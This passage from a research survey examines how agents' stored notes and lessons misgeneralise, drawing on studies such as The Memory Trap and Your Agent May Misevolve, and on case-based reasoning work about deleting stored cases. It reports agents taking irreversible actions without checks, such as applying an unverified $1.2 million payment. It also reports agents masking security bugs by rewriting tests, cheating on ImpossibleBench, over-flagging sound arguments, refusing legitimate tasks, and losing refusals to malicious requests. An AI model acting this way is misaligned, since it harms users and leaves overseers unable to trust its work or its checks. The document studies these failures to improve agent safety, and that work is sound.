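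A proper test would need hazards at known points in each task. Researchers could create 200 long clean-up jobs, each with a database table that is still in use but has a misleading name, and never mention deletion in the request. They could then compare agents that search for lessons once, agents that search before each deletion, and agents that always have the lesson loaded. Another set of runs could replace the lesson with irrelevant advice of the same length, to measure how often the agent asks the table's owner even without the lesson.

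A company could collect similar figures from its own agents by recording which lessons were in the context at every deletion and whether the agent asked first. Someone would also have to check a sample of the deletions where no lesson appeared, because the log of retrieved lessons isn't enough to tell which of them needed one.

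## Whether a lesson is applied only where it holds

Every lesson has a scope, the set of situations in which it holds, and an agent can do harm by following a good lesson outside its scope. Suppose a guard searches for lessons before every deletion and always finds "confirm with the owner before deleting a table". It will find that lesson even when the agent is deleting one of its own scratch tables.

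Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied this problem in six recent models. They gave agents harmless tasks and let them keep notes. They found that the notes led to unsafe actions in later, unrelated tasks, even though nobody had attacked the agents or given them false information.

### Two ways to stretch a lesson

An agent can make a lesson too broad when it writes the note. "Ask the owner before deleting a table that you didn't create" might become "ask before deleting anything". It can also apply a correctly worded note too broadly when it reads it later, for example by asking permission to empty a cache because it has a lesson about tables.

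Liang and colleagues describe the difference with three sets:

- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the original experience, H, justifies the lesson.
- sc(m) is the set of situations that the wording of the memory, m, covers.
- sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which the agent, π, acts on the memory.

Write-time overgeneralisation means that sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Suppose the agent acts on the note in a situation x outside sc(H). If x is inside sc(m), the agent has followed an overbroad note. If x is outside sc(m), the agent has applied the note beyond its wording, which is read-time overgeneralisation.

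In their minimal example, acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. A full note records both the action and the context, (act, c₀), while a gist records only the action, (act, ·). An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with the full note. With the gist, its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to

P(x ≠ c₀)

which is the share of later situations that differ from the original one. If that share is 90%, the agent does harm 90% of the time, although the remembered action is still correct where the agent learned it.

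A raw transcript records the whole experience, so it has the same scope as the experience. If it leads an agent to take an unwarranted action, the error must arise when the agent reads it. The experiments therefore compare agents that have no memory, a raw transcript, or a note that the same model wrote about the same session.

### Permission to skip a question

The first experiment began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old TODO file or revoking an unused development token. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note.

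In a new session, the agent then received the note and one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, half from coding and half from everyday life, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal a problem. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, and the median was 2 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

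Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the group of tasks. In one case, Sonnet had deleted some benchmark results and noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet applied it without checking in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

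The prompt for these tasks also included a standing instruction to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted, but the agent largely followed the notes instead. A company that relies on a few permanent safety rules should therefore make them more specific than this instruction, and test whether the agent still follows them when its memory contains other notes.

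A user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" probably does mean more than one file, which is a reasonable defence of some of the notes. But it doesn't explain why agents also skipped checks they could have run without bothering anybody. The effect also appeared when the user had said only "you should prioritize speed here". Just 32 of 575 notes tied that request to the task at hand, and Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51–72% of episodes with such notes.

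### Notes and transcripts compared

Liang and colleagues had a model rate how broad a permission each instruction and note gave, from 0 (one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission, including for irreversible actions that affect other people). The model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instructions they were based on, by about two levels on average.

Narrower wording helped only a little. Notes at level 2 or below still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broader notes at level 4. This is good evidence that a company can't find its dangerous notes just by reading them, but weaker evidence that correctly worded notes would fail. The typical instruction was at level 1, so a level 2 note could already be too broad.

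The transcripts give a clearer view of what happens at read time. These are the rates of unsafe action on the 200 tasks in which the agent should have asked the user, averaged over coding and everyday life:

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
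| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Transcripts were much safer than notes for the first three models, but they still made every model less safe than it was without memory. They also offered little protection in 47 scenarios where the agent had to carry out a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time in them, whether it had a transcript or a note. Liang and colleagues don't know why batches are different.

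OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% of theirs. Its notes still increased unsafe actions in coding and everyday life.

Keeping the raw record would therefore reduce the problem for many models but not remove it. The drawback is that raw records were less helpful than distilled lessons for finishing ordinary tasks in the ReasoningBank tests.

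### A good repair in the wrong place

The permission notes recorded what a user wanted. A second experiment used notes about how to do a job, which are closer to the lessons in most lesson stores. Agents repaired software in which someone had deliberately changed a function, but its test still checked for the old behaviour. The function's code was read-only, so the right repair was to update the test.

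After ten such repairs, the agents faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the bug. Liang and colleagues counted a defect as masked if the final test no longer detected it.

| Model | Masked, no memory | Masked, transcripts | Masked, own notes |
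|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

In about four-fifths of the masked tests, the agent kept the test but changed the expected answer to the wrong one, so the test would fail if somebody later fixed the code. In one run, Opus 4.7 recognised that the permission check had a security bug and rewrote the test anyway, in line with its "usual pattern".

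Only Sonnet 4.6 masked more defects with transcripts than without memory, so most of the harm here seems to come from condensing the repairs into a procedure. After just one repair, both Sonnet models masked more than half of the defects.

The same notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. The cheating rate rose from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8, but only from 18% to 19% for Fable 5. These figures count runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among finished runs, Fable's rate rose from 22% to 34%, though this comparison is also imperfect because memory changes which runs finish.

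### Caution also spreads

The notes so far made agents less careful, whereas a safety lesson is supposed to make them more careful. Another experiment suggests that applying such a lesson where it doesn't hold can also do harm.

Users told the agents about setbacks, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained about being reassured instead of corrected. From these conversations, the agents wrote what Liang and colleagues call rigor notes. In later sessions, the agents commented on 40 logically sound arguments. Without memory, each Claude model reported a flaw at most 4% of the time. With rigor notes, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. With the notes, all five Claude models also gave lower grades to strong proofs from a mathematics olympiad benchmark.

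Notes from users who had wanted kindness had the opposite effect. Without memory, Opus 4.7 missed an error in an unrelated calculation about playing cards in two of ten runs. With ten different kindness notes, it missed the error nine times.

Fable 5 mostly resisted the permission and repair notes but not the rigor notes. This may be because training makes a model less likely to follow a note that removes a check, but not one that adds checks. If so, better models won't necessarily be better at applying safety lessons only where they hold.

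Rigor notes are also the closest thing in these experiments to safety lessons. They require stricter checking after something went wrong because nobody checked carefully, which is also how the deletion lesson arose. An agent that applied the deletion lesson too broadly could send the staff so many requests that they began to approve them without reading them.

The comparison is limited because none of the notes was a safety lesson and five of the six models came from Anthropic. The agents also got the notes automatically at the start of a session, whereas in a real lesson store, a search about payments might never bring up a note about deleting benchmark results. A note in a permanently loaded core would always be there, however. Liang and colleagues designed the later tasks to fall outside the notes' scope, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

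Sun and colleagues tested excessive caution more directly by putting examples of past refusals in the context before giving agents legitimate tasks. With 20 refusals in context, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of these tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B refused only 0.8%. The examples were refusals rather than written lessons, but the result suggests that the effect of cautious memories on legitimate tasks varies greatly between models.

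A safety memory can reduce wrongful refusals. *Membrane* (2026) reports tests of a guard with a "contrastive" safety memory on harmless prompts that other people had written. The memory cut wrongful refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on one test set, XSTest, and from 56.9% to 33.5% on a harder one, OR-Bench-Hard. The guard still blocked about 90% of the plainly harmful prompts in XSTest. SafeHarbor's stored exemptions helped similarly, so it seems worthwhile to record what a lesson doesn't forbid. Both results concern a decision to allow or refuse, which is easier than applying a lesson halfway through a long job.

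### Where similar problems need opposite answers

Researchers in case-based reasoning have a way to find where a broad lesson is most likely to fail. Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2007) argue in *When Similar Problems Don't Have Similar Solutions* that the field's basic assumption, that similar problems have similar solutions, can fail near a boundary between two answers. An example of such a boundary is the one between tables the agent should ask about and tables it can delete without asking.

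In an earlier paper, *Complexity Profiling for Informed Case-Base Editing* (2006), they measured how close a stored case is to a boundary. For each k from 1 to a chosen K, let P_k be the share of the case's k nearest neighbours that have the same answer as the case. Then

complexity = 1 − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K

Suppose the right answer in a stored case is "ask", and its four nearest neighbours, from nearest to farthest, have the answers "ask", "delete", "ask" and "delete". For k = 1 to 4, P_k is 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. These values average 0.67, so the complexity is 0.33. The nearest neighbour counts the most because every P_k includes it.

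| Answers of the four nearest neighbours | Complexity | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ask, ask, ask, ask | 0 | Possibly redundant |
| ask, delete, ask, delete | 0.33 | Near a boundary |
| delete, delete, delete, delete | 1 | Possibly an error |

A company could calculate this complexity for its agent's past decisions. One broad lesson is probably enough where complexity is close to zero, but where it is higher, the lesson needs conditions and the company needs more examples from both sides of the boundary. In *Complexity-Guided Case Discovery for Case Based Reasoning* (2005), Massie, Craw and Wiratunga used a local complexity measure to search for new cases near boundaries, and the added cases made the case bases significantly more accurate. The local rules that Kim and colleagues built into LiSA also concentrate on areas near boundaries.

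The last row of the table shows a safety risk. If an agent has deleted hundreds of disposable tables and one live one, the record of the live table may be surrounded by cases in which deletion was right. It then looks just like a labelling mistake, and a program that cleans up the case base might remove the only record of the accident.

Massie and colleagues found that the best amount of cleaning depends on the domain. They compared each case's distance from neighbours with the same answer to its distance from neighbours with a different answer, and removed cases that were too close to the latter. On a breast cancer dataset, their method removed a third of the cases and raised accuracy from 67.1% to 75.8%. On a dataset about the lymphatic system, it lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 79.8%, and a standard method called RENN lowered it to 76.5%. Cummins and Bridge compared eight cleaning methods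 in *On dataset complexity for case base maintenance* (2011) and concluded that RENN may oversimplify the boundaries between answers.

Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Losing a table of customer orders is much worse than asking ten unnecessary questions, so a person should review a high-complexity safety case before a program deletes the case.

### Storing the limits with the lesson

Liang and colleagues suggest three remedies in their appendix. Developers could train models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. The software around the agent could store each memory with its scope, and ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Developers could also train models to treat remembered preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high. These remedies are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

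The closest it comes is a test in which the memory file already held a harmless user profile, for example about gardening, when the agent wrote its permission note. As the profile grew to about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80.1% to 52.8%, because fewer notes stated a standing rule. The notes that did state one were as harmful as before. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had no comparable drop.

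*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) gives each memory explicit conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. After an agent uses a memory, a model compares those conditions with what the agent could see before it acted. If they don't match, the model can add a condition. For the deletion lesson, it might add "avoid when the agent created the table during this task". But this check happens after the agent has used the lesson, so it doesn't prevent the first mistake. The falsification-gated method can narrow a lesson's scope earlier because it tests the lesson on boundary cases before storing it.

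*Who Remembers What?* (2026) limits memories by user and by agent. Some entries are available to everyone, while others belong to one user, one agent, or one user's work with one agent. Without the user level, the system followed 81% of preferences instead of 90%, the largest drop from removing any level. This design could stop one person's preference for speed from affecting a colleague, but it wouldn't stop a permission given during a coding task from affecting a payment that the same user later asks the same agent to make.

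Two benchmarks suggest that ordinary memory systems handle such limits badly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested preferences about how an assistant should interact with its user, and found that every memory system it tried wrongly carried them from one context into another. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which an agent applies one person's preference to other people. For example, a user's preference for quick decisions might influence a group's decision. Both benchmarks test preferences rather than safety lessons, but an agent using safety lessons also has to work out when a memory applies.

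### Carrying safety lessons to new domains

A lesson applied only in its original setting would not be overused, but it would prevent few accidents. An agent that has learned to ask before deleting a live table should also be careful with a storage bucket full of customer files. There is little direct evidence on how well such lessons transfer to new settings when they are written down. AGrail's checks neither helped nor did much harm when Luo and colleagues transferred them to hospital records, while the components SafeCoEvo learned kept most of their benefit in new scenarios.

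*REINS* (2026) reports a more controlled test of a system that learns safety rules for driving. The experiment moved a set of rules to a different driving domain and either froze the set or let the system keep adding to it. The failure rate at the end of the test was 11.20% with frozen rules and 6.21% with continued learning. In the original domain, the rates were 9.63% and 5.67%. Much of the safety in both domains therefore came from continued learning, and the paper says its results aren't evidence of strong transfer without it.

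Lessons about ordinary failures don't always transfer well either, even when they are correct. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) kept only lessons that people had checked by hand. These lessons modestly helped agents recover the tasks the lessons came from in all five combinations of model, method and benchmark. On new tasks, agents with the lessons did no better than agents without them in four of the five combinations. The researchers found that the lessons were still tied to specific steps and conditions of the original tasks.

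This seems to conflict with the results for permission notes, which affected everyday tasks about as strongly as coding tasks. A likely explanation is that permission to skip a question is easy to apply anywhere because it only removes a step. A useful safety lesson usually adds a step, and the agent has to work out the equivalent step in a new domain. That might be asking the owner of a table, or comparing the account number on a payment with an earlier invoice.

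Training doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) examined trained agents in several settings, including a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records. It attributes at least part of the failure to generalize to the complex relationship between a task and the safe way to do it. An agent can learn to do a new task before it learns what makes that task dangerous.

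But some trained defences do transfer. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a small component that adds a safety signal to a frozen model before each action. It is meant to stop attackers who split a harmful job into several innocent-looking requests. After training in one tool domain, the defence kept the attackers' success rate below 7% in eight others. This supports the view that training can produce a more general kind of caution than a collection of notes. However, the defence requires access to the model's internals, and it detects malicious requests rather than an agent's own mistakes.

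### A test with matched pairs

The best test would change only the fact that decides whether a lesson applies. *PairPref* (2026) does this for preferences by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. For safety lessons, each pair of tasks could give an agent the same request to free up space and a table with the same name. The table would be in use in one task, and in the other the agent would have created it a few minutes earlier.

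The researchers would then calculate two numbers:

benefit = change in the rate of asking about live tables

overshoot = change in the rate of asking about scratch tables

Suppose a lesson raises how often an agent asks from 40% to 90% for live tables and from 5% to 45% for scratch tables. The benefit is 50 percentage points, but the overshoot is 40, so the agent has mostly learned to ask about everything. If the overshoot were only 3 points, the agent would have learned the distinction.

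The test should compare a lesson the agent wrote after a real mistake, the raw record of that mistake, a lesson written by a person that states exactly when it applies, and, as the usual control, irrelevant text of the same length. Repeating the test with storage buckets and payroll files would show whether the lesson still helps in new domains, and whether the agent still applies it where it doesn't hold.

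*The Memory Trap* included no notes written by people, so the carefully worded lesson would add the most information. If that lesson helped a lot and rarely overshot, developers could concentrate on helping agents write better lessons. If it overshot as much as the agent's own lesson, better wording wouldn't be enough, and companies would need to change how the model uses its memory or enforce the limits outside the model.

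## What happens as the store of lessons grows

Even a well-scoped lesson is stored with everything else the agent has written. After a year, that could be a thousand lessons, most of them about finishing ordinary work. Together, these lessons can make the agent worse even if each one is useful on its own.

### The utility problem

Researchers first encountered this difficulty in the 1980s, in a planning program called PRODIGY/EBL that Steven Minton studied. The program learned control rules about which options to try or reject at each step of a search. But it had to compare every rule with its situation at every step. As the rules multiplied, these comparisons could take more time than the rules saved, so learning made the program slower. Researchers call this the utility problem, where learning meant to improve a system's performance makes it worse. When the cause is the number of entries,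 they call it swamping.

Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* (1994), worked out when swamping begins. Let C be the number of steps a program searches without learned knowledge, C′ the number with it, and R the cost of an ordinary step. Learning then saves R × (C − C′). A program with control rules pays for matching at each of the remaining C′ steps, so it loses time overall once the extra cost of each match exceeds

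R × (C − C′) / C′

A case-based system retrieves only once per problem, so that retrieval can take as long as the whole saving, R × (C − C′), before the benefit is lost. Suppose learning shortens a search from 1,000 steps to 10, at a millisecond per step. The rule-based program can spend up to 99 milliseconds on each match, and the case-based system can spend up to 990 on its single retrieval. Case-based systems are therefore more resistant to swamping, but they aren't immune, because retrieval time can keep rising while the time saved is limited. Francis and Ram warned in *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning* (1993) that parallel hardware wouldn't fully solve the problem.

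A modern computer can compare a request with thousands of embeddings in a fraction of a second, so search time rarely limits a lesson store as much as space in the context does. Search time does add up, though, when an agent searches before every step of a task, as PRODIGY did.

### Minton's formula

Minton's remedy was to score each rule and delete those with a negative score. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, give the formula as

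utility = (application frequency × average savings) − match cost

Suppose it costs 0.05 seconds per task to keep a lesson in the search. These are the scores for a common shortcut and for a rarely needed safety lesson:

| Lesson | Share of tasks that use it | Value of each use | Utility per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 30% | 2 seconds | 0.55 seconds | Kept |
| Safety lesson, counting working time only | 0.01% | 60 seconds | −0.04 seconds | Deleted |
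| Safety lesson, counting avoided harm | 0.01% | 36,000 seconds | 3.55 seconds | Kept |

The 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, might be the time staff would need to restore the order page after a bad deletion. The safety lesson is worth keeping if each use avoids more than 500 seconds of harm, and most serious accidents would easily cause more than that. So the formula can protect safety lessons, but only if someone estimates the harm that the prevented accidents would have caused.

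Counting uses in a log can also miss lessons that are rarely needed. If an agent needs a lesson once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that it won't need it in the first 1,000. The measured frequency is then zero, and the lesson scores −0.05 however high a value the company assigns to the harm. For rare accidents, the frequency has to come from a person's estimate or from other companies' experience.

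According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's account of the project, the problem-solving program PRODIGY typically kept about 20% of the rules it learned, deleted the rest, and solved problems two to three times as fast with the rules it kept. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or conflicts between goals. This is mildly encouraging for stores of failure lessons, but Zito-Wolf suggests that the kinds of problem or the program's design may explain the pattern.

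Zito-Wolf also points out that poor rules can be credited with savings that good ones produced. Duplicates in a lesson store could likewise draw credit away from each other. If thirteen near-identical copies of the shortcut shared its 30% of tasks equally, each would have a slightly negative score, and a program that deleted them all at once would lose a useful lesson.

### Coverage and reachability

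Smyth and Keane objected that the formula measures only how much time a case saves. In a case-based system, a rarely used case may be the only one that can solve a certain kind of problem, and deleting it reduces the system's competence, the range of problems it can solve. They therefore proposed two ways to describe what a case contributes:

- The coverage of a case is the set of problems it can solve.
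- The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it.

Nobody can list all future problems, so Smyth and Keane use the stored cases as a sample of them. The program checks which stored cases could solve which others and sorts them into four types. The examples below apply the same idea to lessons:

| Type | Meaning | Example | Order of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | Another case covers all the same problems and more | "Ask before deleting a table named tmp", stored alongside "ask before deleting any table you didn't create" | 1 |
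| Support | Several cases cover the same problems | Three wordings of a lesson about checking invoices | 2 |
| Spanning | Its coverage links areas that other cases also cover | A lesson on database backups, stored alongside one on databases and one on backup files | 3 |
| Pivotal | No other case can solve its problem | The only lesson about the payment server's nightly run | 4 |

Their method, footprint deletion, removes cases in this order, taking support cases from the largest group first so that the last copy is likely to survive. A variant, footprint-utility deletion, uses Minton's score to choose between cases of the same type.

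### The property valuation test

Smyth and Keane tested these methods on a program that valued houses. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems without any learning. The researchers then let it store new cases as it worked, up to a limit of 75. After 25 problems the store was full, and the program had to delete a case each time it added one.

| Deletion method | Competence at the end |
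|---|---|
| Footprint | 100% |
| Footprint-utility | 100% |
| Random | 86% |
| Utility | 80% |

Minton's formula left the program less competent than it was before it learned anything, and less competent than random deletion did. The size limit didn't cause this. Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal and 25 belonged to seven support groups, so the 20 pivotal cases plus one from each group, 27 in all, could have solved every problem. When Smyth and Keane repeated the test with a limit of just over 25 cases, the footprint methods reached about 90% competence, while Minton's formula and random deletion reached about 60%.

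This was a small test in one domain, and Smyth and Keane call the results preliminary. But the results are encouraging for rare safety lessons, because a lesson about an unusual hazard is likely to be pivotal, and footprint deletion protects pivotal lessons no matter how rarely the agent uses them.

Lessons are harder to sort than house valuations, where a program could check whether one house's price gave a good estimate for another. If the program judged lessons by their wording, "be careful with important data" would cover everything that "ask the owner before deleting a table" covers, and much more. The program would then class the specific lesson as auxiliary and delete it first, although an agent is much more likely to act on it than on the vague one. The program should therefore judge coverage by what the agent does with each lesson in tests. A mistaken lesson that resembles nothing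 else in the store would also look pivotal, so being pivotal isn't enough to show that a lesson is good.

### What the model can do without the lesson

Smyth and Keane explain that Minton's formula had worked well in PRODIGY because that program could solve any problem from first principles, so deleting a useful rule only made it slower. Their own system needed cases to solve any problem.

A language model with an empty lesson store will still attempt to clean up a database, and it will often act sensibly. A lesson is therefore pivotal only if no other lesson covers the situation and the model wouldn't act well there unaided. For example, a capable model may already know to look for a backup before deleting data, but it can't know without being told that a particular company keeps real customer orders in its test database.

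But the comparison with PRODIGY is limited, because PRODIGY still reached a correct solution when it lacked a rule, just after a longer search, while an agent that lacks a lesson may quickly and confidently delete the wrong table. Removing one lesson and leaving the rest of the store in place would show what the agent does in the situations that lesson was written for.

Whether memory helps will depend on the model. Chen and colleagues tested five models on bug-fixing tasks and found that memory helped those in a middle range of ability but made the strongest ones worse. They suggest a short trial without memory for each model. They ran each model only once, so the exact range is uncertain, but the advice is sensible for any company that changes models often. The trial needs to include dangerous situations, because a strong model could score better on average without memory but lack the one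 fact that would have prevented an accident.

### When some problems are much more common

Footprint deletion assumes that future problems will resemble the stored cases. Leake and Wilson (2000), in *Remembering Why to Remember*, examined what happens when most problems are of a few kinds. They used a route planner for a network of three cities, with 95% of requests coming from one or two of them.

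Their method scores a case by how much work it saves on each problem it covers, compared with the worst alternative case that could solve the same problem:

score(c) = Σ (1 − cost of adapting c / cost of adapting the worst alternative)

The program adds up these savings, giving more weight to problems expected to come up more often. At the same store size, this reduced the median effort of solving a problem in all but one of the tests, compared with a method that considered only coverage. The benefit was largest when a single city received most of the requests.

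This is a clear improvement for a route planner, but a safety store that followed the same rule could lose its rare lessons. The median also doesn't show how badly the planner did on its least common requests, and Leake and Wilson included only problems that it could solve within a fixed amount of effort. For safety, the weight should be the expected frequency multiplied by the expected harm. A lesson that saves two seconds on each of 5,000 tasks saves 10,000 seconds in total, less than a third of the time saved by avoiding one ten-hour outage.

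Leake and Wilson accept that efficiency may be a sufficient guide to which cases to delete if the system can solve every problem from scratch. They think competence should count for much more when nobody can reconstruct a deleted case. Many safety lessons can't be reconstructed, because relearning them from experience would require having the accident again.

### Choosing what to add

A system can also control growth by storing cases selectively. In *Remembering to Add*, Zhu and Yang (1999) proposed building a case base by addition instead of deletion. As Leake and Wilson describe it, the program repeatedly adds the candidate that increases coverage the most. Zhu and Yang proved that the resulting coverage is always within a fixed margin of the best possible case base's coverage, and found that it was often much closer.

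This works for a company that already has a large collection of incident reports, but an agent receives its experiences one at a time. *Case-Base Maintenance* (Zhang, Zhang and Leake, 2016) adapted a method for this situation. The program builds several small candidate stores in parallel, each requiring a different minimum improvement before it accepts a new case, and uses the best one. On a stream of 1,000 travel packages with a limit of 50 cases, its coverage started below that of two methods that periodically cleaned up the store, but eventually overtook both. One of the periodic methods retrieved closer matches throughout.

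The program judged the value of a new case on a separate sample of 50. If a hazard comes up once in 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of containing it, so a lesson about that hazard would appear to add nothing. A company using such a method would have to add known accidents and near misses to the sample by hand.

### Agents that copy their past work

Experiments with language-model agents show that, apart from the danger of swamping, a growing store can lower the quality of what an agent does. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* studied three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent kept records of past tasks with its own outputs and retrieved one to four of these records as examples.

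The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. The researchers call this experience-following. It is helpful when the old output was right. When it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and may then store the new output as another example. The researchers compared four rules for adding records:

| Rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
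|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the initial records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

After storing everything, the hospital agent had 2,411 records and did worse than with its original 100. The driving agent did worse even when a language model selected its records. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with the correct paths, its performance improved immediately, and its lead over the uncorrected version grew over time, both when it stored everything and when a language model selected its records. This is strong evidence that errors in the records, and not just the number of records, caused much of the harm.

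The last rule in the table stands for careful human review, which the researchers simulated by checking each output against the known answer. Few companies could review every task so accurately.

Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the hospital agent's accuracy further, from 38.9% to 42.7%. But the benefit of deletion also depended on the quality of the judge. When a language model judged the network agent's results, the same deletion rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

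Every 200 tasks, another rule deleted any record that the agent hadn't retrieved in that time. This cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy, so most of the records were redundant for ordinary work. But the rule is risky for safety because it can delete lessons that are rarely needed. If a safety lesson were needed once in 10,000 tasks and retrieved only then, it would have a 98% chance of being deleted at the first clean-up, and losing it would hardly change the average accuracy.

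Deleting a bad entry may also come too late. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent writes new entries based on older ones, deleting the original doesn't remove the entries derived from it. If an agent has already turned one mistaken record into five lessons, somebody has to know where those lessons came from to remove them.

These three agents stored raw records. The effect may be weaker for distilled lessons, because Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that corrupting such lessons often made little difference.

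### Ordinary experience can weaken refusals

The studies so far measured how well agents do their jobs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether memories of ordinary work can also make an agent less safe. They had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repairs and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then gave it a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code.

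| Condition | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Learned strategies in the context | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Strategies labelled "for reference only" | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights did not change, so a short text about fixing bugs suppressed much of the caution that training had produced. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself restored only part of that caution.

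In contrast, Sun and colleagues found that a history of ordinary tasks made all seven of their models safer. The kind of memory may explain the difference. Their histories recorded jobs such as checking a balance, whereas Shao and colleagues used strategies for writing code successfully, which is also what the malicious requests asked for. Shao and colleagues had no control with neutral text of the same length, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the content of the strategies.

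Their other experiments tested agents that learn what gets a good rating. The researchers wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent had earned good feedback by reassuring people, and then suggested deep breathing to someone with a gunshot wound. None of the seven models acted unsafely in these cases without memory, but with memory they acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average, or 51.4% with the "for reference only" instruction. Because the histories were designed to mislead, these rates don't show how often the problem would arise naturally.

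Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer-service conversations and let the agent's memory develop by itself. They tested the agent every ten rounds, and its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. In contrast, models that trained on their own outputs lost safety gradually.

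A single entry caused this collapse, so there may be no safe size for a store, and there may be no gradual decline for the company to notice first. Running a short set of safety tests after each batch of new lessons would be better than waiting for a fixed date. The entry also came from a successful task, and a store that accepts lessons from well-rated tasks will include many that nobody would recognise as relevant to safety.

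### How near-duplicates hide a rare lesson

A growing store can also make a safety lesson ineffective without changing or deleting it. When the agent had to free up space on the analytics server, the deletion lesson came third in the search, with a similarity of 0.71. If the agent later writes another lesson about disk quotas that scores 0.77 in the same search, the deletion lesson drops to fourth, and an agent that retrieves three lessons no longer sees it.

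How quickly this happens depends on how often other lessons score higher. Suppose each of the other lessons has a 1% chance of outranking the deletion lesson on a request where the agent needs it, independently of the rest. The deletion lesson reaches the agent only if fewer than k of them do:

| Other lessons in the store | Chance of retrieval, k = 3 | Chance of retrieval, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
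| 100 | 92% | over 99% |
| 300 | 42% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 46% |

In a real store the lessons wouldn't be independent, because near-duplicates have nearly the same score. If one outranks the deletion lesson, the others probably do too. Three wordings of "check the disk quota first" could then take all three places, and the agent would get only one piece of advice.

Agents seem prone to producing such duplicates. According to *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026), an agent that stores its own experiences makes the entries more alike and harder for a search to tell apart. The paper cites an earlier study in which an agent with a self-updating store became less accurate than one with no memory, while the same agent with a frozen store stayed steady. The researchers tested measures of how similar memories are on average, using 805 snapshots of agents' memories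 from 13 memory methods, and found that these measures did not predict collapse. For safety lessons, a more direct check is to keep a few requests that should bring up each lesson and regularly record where the lesson ranks in the search results.

Retrieving more lessons helps only up to a point, as in the Memento tests. *MemCollab* (2026) reports that performance rose and then fell, with the turning point depending on the task. *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026) reports a similar decline on 200 software repairs and attributes it to irrelevant text in the context. Both studies measured ordinary performance. A company might accept slightly worse work if the agent saw the deletion lesson more often, but with a thousand lessons stored, even retrieving ten at a time would miss it more than half the time in the example above.

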